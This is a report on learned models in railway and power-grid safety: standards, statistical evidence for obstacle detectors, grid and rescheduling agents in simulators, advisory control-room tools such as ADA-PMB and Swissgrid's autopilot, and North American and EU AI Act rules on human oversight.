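EPSF expects people to be able to explain individual decisions, not the whole network, but the time they have to do so varies greatly. Specialists investigating an accident can call in outside help. Immediately after an accident, staff have to decide quickly whether the model is suspect and whether to suspend every identical unit, which could take a whole fleet out of service. An operator who receives advice from a model has even less time. EPSF also assumes that operators can question a warning only if one appears, so a person at the controls offers little protection against a missed danger.

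### The standards at the end of 2026

In EN 50716, CENELEC marks AI and machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation either way for Basic Integrity. Annex C explains that machine learning is still developing and that, despite a great deal of research, there is no generally accepted way to verify and validate it. This has been the common European position since 30 October 2026, the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards.

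A developer can still use a learned model despite the "not recommended" rating by giving a reason specific to the application. But Röhrig points out that the developer would also depart from the standard by being unable to carry out many of the required activities or produce many of the required documents. The rules for the train as a whole, including EN 50129 and the EU's risk assessment process, still apply.

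Developers can borrow methods from other fields. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general 2024 report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI by technology and by how a system uses it. It identifies a major challenge where a model's learned values are too complex for people to understand and verify. ISO/PAS 8800, published for road vehicles in December 2024, describes how to build a safety argument over a model's lifetime, but Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the safety requirements an AI has to meet. Meller and colleagues reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. For most of these, they found too little experience to say how to apply the methods at a particular SIL. A developer therefore has to show in each case that the chosen methods are effective enough.

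Railways have also begun to write their own documents. Siemens Mobility and Fraunhofer IKS developed a way to describe the conditions in which a driverless train may run, and the German standards bodies published it in May 2025 as DIN DKE SPEC 99004. A companion document defines terms. Both should help developers and assessors agree on what they are discussing, but neither specifies how much evidence is enough.

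### Measuring the errors or keeping the model out

Engineers disagree about whether a measured error rate should ever count as proof that a learned component is safe. Braband and Schäbe would allow it within the existing standards if developers froze the model, tested it on a large and representative sample, and calculated an upper limit on its error rate. They warn against enlarging the sample by reusing the same data, because this adds little new information. They expect testing to be enough only for low safety integrity levels, such as SIL 1. For higher levels, developers would usually need a mathematical argument based on how the data arise, such as the physics of a sensor. Such an argument might be possible for a simple sensor but would be very difficult for a camera on an open railway line.

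Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own requirements, training data and tests. An assessor could then trace a requirement such as "detect an adult on straight track in daytime rain" to particular pictures and results, restoring some of the traceability that neural networks lack. This could require a lot of testing. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six types of obstacle and three track layouts make 360 combinations. Supporting the 1 percent target in each one would take 300 encounters without a miss, or 108,000 in total. Even then, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of integrity. Other detectors, monitors and plausibility checks would have to provide the rest of the required integrity.

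CENELEC's recommendation reflects the opposite view, that learned models should stay out of safety functions. Röhrig's findings are a good argument for it. Developers can find a learned model's errors only by testing, so the safety case relies most on tests, which can't cover every situation. ClearSy's track-checking design avoids this problem by having a network propose a path and an ordinary program verify it.

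But excluding learned models also has a drawback. Meller and colleagues consider conventional automation inadequate for detecting obstacles on an open line, so for now the alternative is a human driver, who often cannot stop in time either. Designs like ClearSy's also require a simple check that catches the dangerous errors, and nobody has found one for every task.

The case for statistical evidence is much stronger at a target of 1 percent than at one failure in a billion hours. A large testing programme could cover a few hundred or even 100,000 encounters. It is harder to show that those encounters resemble the ones the train will meet, and safe.trAIn did not solve that problem. Until someone does, a learned detector is easier to justify as an addition to a driver's own observation than as a replacement for it.

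Railway approvals have been consistent with this. In 2022, Braband and Schäbe wrote that nobody had obtained approval for an AI that makes a safety decision alone. In September 2025, Röhrig still knew of no obstacle detector that fully replaces a driver, or of any major progress elsewhere during the project. Developers have continued to run trials. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes a project in which Alstom, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Technical University of Berlin developed and tested signal and obstacle detection for existing trains. The system is meant for branch lines without ETCS, where the software would have to read lineside signals and watch the track.

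## Learned agents in grid and rail control rooms

As of late 2026, learned agents that switch substations or reschedule trains still run mostly in simulators. The AI tools in real control rooms mainly give advice, and the best-documented ones rely mostly on conventional optimisation. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has gone further by using an AI tool that calls up balancing power by itself.

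### How an agent relieves an overloaded line

Operators can sometimes reduce the load on a power line without changing any generator's output. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines and generators connect to, joined by a switch. Opening the switch splits the substation into two connection points, so power takes different routes.

Suppose two generators at one substation send 150 MW each to a city over two lines, each with a limit of 180 MW. One line is twice as long as the other, so it takes half as much power. When the substation's two busbars are joined, the short line carries 200 MW, which is 20 MW over its limit, and the long line carries 100 MW. The operator connects one generator and the short line to the first busbar, connects the other generator and the long line to the second, and opens the switch between the busbars. Each line now carries 150 MW, and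 nobody has to pay a power station to change its output. But if either line fails, its generator loses its only connection.

A large grid has far too many such arrangements for people to try them all, so the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held between 2019 and 2023, invited researchers to build agents that choose them. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several agents on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each run covered up to four weeks in 8,064 five-minute steps and ended early if the grid collapsed.

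The agent's state is a set of readings from the grid. Agents that received only the load on each line learned fastest, and adding voltages and other readings made learning slower and less consistent. An action rearranges the grid's connections, and removing mirror images leaves about 200 possible actions. The simplest reward, a yes-or-no signal for whether the grid survived, was the most successful.

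The best agent does nothing until a line reaches 98 percent of its limit. It then uses a simulator to try sequences of actions, a method borrowed from the game-playing program AlphaZero. There are more than 8 million possible sequences of three actions, but the agent runs at most a few hundred simulations before each decision, so it must focus on promising ones.

| Agent | Average survival, out of 28 days |
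| --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2.9 days |
| Learned, changes generator outputs | 5.8 days |
| Learned, switches connections | 11.3 days |
| The same, with better training and hand-written rules | 25.7 days |
| Searches ahead, original reward | 26.0 days |
| Searches ahead, survival reward | 27.6 days |

One basic learned agent lasted about seven hours, so it was much worse than doing nothing.

The last agent survived 98.4 percent of the time available, and Zetto and colleagues consider this benchmark effectively solved. But average survival is different from the share of runs that end in collapse. On average the agent lost μ = 127 steps per run, with a standard deviation of σ = 515 steps across the scenarios. With those figures, the share of runs that ended early must be at least about

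μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 127² / (127² + 515²) ≈ 6 percent

That is roughly one collapse in 16 months of simulated operation. This rate does not carry over to a real grid because the scenarios are much harsher than normal service. In them, a passive operator would lose the grid within three days. The results come from each agent's best point during training, so they probably overstate performance a little.

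The survival reward also gives an agent no direct incentive to keep the network able to withstand the loss of any one line, a standard that grid operators plan for. The agent may choose an arrangement like the split substation above and receive no penalty for leaving the generator with a single connection.

Learning contributed less to these results than it might seem. An agent that searched ahead without learned guidance still survived 25 days on average, and programs based on hand-written rules or brute-force search took several top-three places in the competitions. If most of the skill comes from the search, an assessor can concentrate on the simulator it uses, which is easier to examine than a neural network. The agent will still inherit any errors in that simulator.

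Real grids can have thousands of connection points, and their operators have to watch voltage and stability as well as overloads. A benchmarking study by NESO found no tool for optimising a grid's layout that handles all three automatically, accurately and at scale. It found a few grid operators in early, promising stages of using machine learning for this.

### How an agent reschedules trains

When a train is late, someone has to decide which trains should wait for it, overtake it or take another route. The best decision depends on the goal. Suppose an express reaches a junction four minutes late, just as a stopping train is due to leave. If the stopping train goes first, the express loses another six minutes behind it. If the stopping train waits, it loses five minutes.

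| Choice | Total delay of the trains | Delay of 100 express and 500 local passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping train goes first | 10 minutes | 1,000 passenger-minutes |
| Stopping train waits | 9 minutes | 2,900 passenger-minutes |

An agent rewarded for reducing train delays would hold the stopping train, and one rewarded for reducing passengers' delays would let it go. If the reward depended only on how many trains arrived, it would be the same for both choices.

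Researchers test such agents in Flatland, an open-source simulator in which trains move across a map one cell at a time and sometimes break down. At each step a train can go forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, whose team includes staff of the Swiss railway SBB, found that a single model gets too little practice at deciding when trains should depart. Each train departs only once but makes many decisions along the way. They therefore trained two models:

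| | Departure model | Routing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | How full the network is, the time left, and conflicts with trains already running | Distances and blockages ahead, and what the next train on the path observes |
| Actions | Depart or wait | Keep to the planned path, deviate or stop |

The goal was to get as many trains as possible to their destinations without deadlock, in which trains block each other permanently. Reducing delay came second. The models learned by copying a planner that searches ahead, and the researchers discarded examples from trains that never arrived.

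With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planner that had won the 2020 Flatland competition got the most trains to their destinations. With 80 trains, the learned models did best. About half of the trains arrived, and on average no more than four were in deadlock. Many of the others never departed, because the departure model held them back until too little time was left. Delays also grew with traffic.

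Castagna and colleagues gave every train the same speed, so about 64 of the 80 trains were moving at once, compared with 46 at mixed speeds. The older methods were built for mixed speeds and did worse here than in their original papers, so the comparison probably favours the new models. The simulation also assumes that trains exchange information perfectly. The test deliberately overloads a small network, and half the trains fail to arrive, so it is more useful for ranking methods than for predicting service.

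Developers can also write "no train is ever deadlocked" as a formal rule for a shield to enforce. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in Flatland.

### AI4REALNET

The EU project AI4REALNET, which helped pay for the Flatland research, is developing agents for grids, railways and air traffic. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. RTE and TenneT, the French and Dutch grid operators, are partners. The project covers three arrangements: a person in full control, a person and an AI learning from each other, and an AI in full control.

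Most of the project's published results are software and test methods. CORDIS reports that one agent, which learned by imitation from graded examples, outperformed agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but the project's public summary gives no figures for the comparison. Other programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures so that researchers can measure how well an agent recovers. *AINETUS*, Bessa's February 2026 presentation of the project's software, describes a plan to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April. This would test whether the programs work together, a step that comes well before a trial in a control room.

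The software includes a tool for predicting when an agent is about to fail. This could give operators more time to take over, but only if false warnings are rare. Suppose the agent fails in one hour out of a thousand. A tool that catches 90 percent of these failures and gives a false warning in 5 percent of normal hours would produce about 55 false warnings for each correct one. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, much as the steam crew at Wootton Bassett learned to get around the warning horn.

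Bessa also describes a railway method that uses learning more cautiously. A slow program works out the best paths for a set of trains. The developers then adjust numbers on a map of the track until a much faster conventional planner produces similar paths. The learned numbers influence which paths the planner prefers, but the planner still checks every path for conflicts. If the numbers were badly wrong, the trains would probably get slow paths or none at all, and those failures are easier to notice and less harmful than conflicting paths.

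### Language models in the control room

Control rooms first used language models for easier tasks. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), from a group of grid operators, describes assistants that answer staff questions about procedures and policies. Using AI to support operating decisions was still a research topic.

Newer tools work with live information. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, offers an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms and picks out the critical ones (EPRI, 2026). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a similar tool from a US national laboratory. It runs on the operator's own computers, so a supplier can't change the model without notice.

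There is little published evidence on how often such tools succeed or make mistakes, and the tests of Rafy's guard did not use a real language model.

An alarm assistant can do harm even if it has no access to equipment. In a storm, a control room might receive 500 alarms in a few minutes. If the assistant reduces them to ten lines and leaves out the one that matters, the grid looks healthier to the operator than it is. FirstEnergy's operators were in that position in 2003, after their alarm program failed. A false alarm is easier to catch than a missing one, because the operator can check it against the measurements.

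A utility could test for omissions by replaying the alarms from old storms. By the 3/p rule, 300 varied cases with no missed critical alarm would support the claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent. Until then, the full alarm list should stay on the screen, and the most serious alarms should bypass the assistant.

### What operators have put into use

| Tool | Advises or acts | Evidence behind it | Who can stop it |
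| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADA-PMB, Deutsche Bahn | Advises | Pilots since 2020, with a comparison of trains that did and did not follow the advice | The dispatcher or signaller, by rejecting a suggestion |
| GridOptions, TenneT | Advises | Checks in the simulator used for operations, and comparison with operators' own plans | The operator, who chooses the plan |
| Optimizer Autopilot, Swissgrid | Acts | Use as an adviser, then a pilot in live operation | Control-room staff supervise it |

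*Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (Richta, 2025) describes a tool at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, that suggests overtakings, track changes and the order of trains at junctions. If a dispatcher accepts a suggestion, a signaller checks that it is safe and carries it out. On stretches that no dispatcher monitors, suggestions go straight to the signaller. Deutsche Bahn first used the tool this way between Munich and Lindau in 2025.

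The core of ADA-PMB is a conventional optimiser that usually takes less than a minute to minimise delays. Hints from a learned model about trains' speed profiles improve its performance by up to about 10 percent. The developers also tried learned hints about when to swap the order of two trains, but these made no significant difference and are not in use. A bad hint should mostly waste computing time, because the optimiser's solution must still satisfy its constraints.

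Around Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 of 10,231 suggestions about the order of trains at junctions, or about 70 percent. Trains that ran as suggested gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average, though the effect varied widely. Richta does not describe a random trial. Staff may have followed the advice mainly in easy cases, where some of the gain would have happened anyway. Deutsche Bahn could settle this by hiding a random selection of suggestions and comparing the results.

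According to Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), a second tool, KI Dispo, aims to improve punctuality for passengers, whereas ADA-PMB aims at punctuality across the network. These goals can conflict, as in the example of the express and the stopping train, so dispatchers who received advice from both tools would need to know which goal takes priority.

TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has a tool called GridOptions that rearranges substations much as the competition agents do, but searches for good arrangements without a learned agent. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations and prepares plans the evening before. It looks for plans that keep line loads low both in normal operation and after the loss of any one element, so it considers the margin that a survival reward leaves out. Often,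 switching only a few substations reduces the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

TenneT found that a new set of plans every day could overwhelm operators, who have to understand a plan before they can use it. The first version in service therefore used a fixed shortlist, which developers update about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each day, the tool calculates how the listed plans would perform. This sacrifices some performance, but staff can study every plan before they need it. A learned agent could likewise propose plans offline, and only the reviewed ones would go on the list.

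Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot corrects imbalances between the electricity Switzerland produces and the electricity it uses. It forecasts the imbalance, then chooses and activates the cheapest suitable reserve. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the software uses the "manual" reserve first and keeps the faster automatic reserve for critical situations. The manual reserve is called that because people used to activate it.

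Swissgrid's tool at first only made recommendations, and staff hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room, which increased the tool's use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it into an autopilot that carries out its own recommendations. Operators still check the results regularly. Dropping the approval step solved the problem of low use, but it also meant that a person could no longer stop a bad decision before it was carried out.

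If the tool overestimates a shortage and calls up 100 MW too much, the automatic reserve has to cut output by 100 MW. That wastes money and leaves less reserve for a real emergency but would not normally cause a blackout, so balancing is a sensible place to start. Steiner gives no error rate and does not explain how much of each decision comes from a learned model or how staff would switch the tool off.

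ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has tools that advise control-room staff, and it expects machine learning to make forecasts more accurate. PJM was still experimenting in November 2024 and warned that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" (PJM, 2024).

### The rules in North America

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is advisory, so a company can ignore it without breaking a reliability standard. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles call for human oversight and a safe way to continue if the AI fails, but they are also voluntary.

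On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a stronger document, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert that lists essential actions for the industry. The alert concerns how large computing sites, such as data centres, affect the grid. It does not cover AI in control rooms.

The binding standards apply to AI only indirectly. A post on the trade site Energy Central points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards neither allow nor forbid AI, because NERC wrote almost all of them before generative AI became important. A company that installs a learned adviser must follow the usual rules on security, software changes and certified operators, but none of these rules requires an outsider to check whether its advice is good.

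### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that draft guidelines limit these components to systems used by companies that their government has designated as critical. The system must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, so tools that only inform people or optimise costs are excluded.

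In the draft's examples, a system that looks for anomalies while monitoring grid stability is high-risk, but one that optimises the grid by forecasting demand is not, provided that something else handles the core safety functions. The test is therefore whether the system protects something, so a monitor that never operates a switch can face stricter rules than an optimiser that acts by itself.

It is hard to say whether an agent that relieves overloaded lines is a high-risk system. Its supplier could call it an optimiser, because relays still protect the equipment, but a regulator could reply that the agent prevents overloads from spreading. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) might not settle the matter even in their final form, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.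 For now, the question does not arise for Swissgrid's tool because Switzerland is outside the EU.

The EU has also postponed the requirements. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. These dates now apply:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety components in electricity supply and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
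| AI in products covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the Act's requirements unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid operator that installs a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the requirements. How long the exemption lasts largely depends on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Since retraining can change a network's output for any input, it would be odd to treat it as routine maintenance.

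For railways, *Article 106* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rail rules on AI safety components. The requirements do not apply to railway equipment directly, so the dates in the table are not deadlines for a train's obstacle detector, though its developer still has to satisfy the railway's own assessors. The Act's list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not rail, so a dispatching assistant such as ADA-PMB is probably not high-risk.

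### When staff nearly always follow the advice

Suppose a utility writes a program to disconnect 500 MW of customers when a particular line fails. If the program opens the breakers itself, it is a remedial action scheme, and the reliability coordinator must review it before use. That review does not apply if the program displays "disconnect 500 MW now" and an operator clicks to confirm, even though the two versions have nearly the same effect when the operator confirms 99 times out of 100.

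EU law partly closes this gap. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so it can be high-risk even if a person is involved. But the draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a road-traffic optimiser that provides insights without directly triggering changes. A supplier would therefore have a reason to describe a tool as informational, even if staff had time only to follow it.

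The gap matters less on a railway than on a grid. If a signaller accepts a bad suggestion from ADA-PMB, the interlocking still blocks any conflicting route, and the likely result is a delay. If a grid operator accepts bad switching advice, the only remaining safeguard may be relays, which can make an overload spread.

Acceptance rates do not show how much protection the person adds. If staff accept 70 percent of all suggestions, good or bad, they stop only 30 percent of the bad ones and lose 30 percent of the good ones. A company can measure the protection by planting bad suggestions in simulator training. If staff catch 19 out of 20 under realistic time pressure, they reduce the harm from bad advice by a factor of about 20. If they catch only two of the 20, reviewers should treat the advisory software as an automatic controller.
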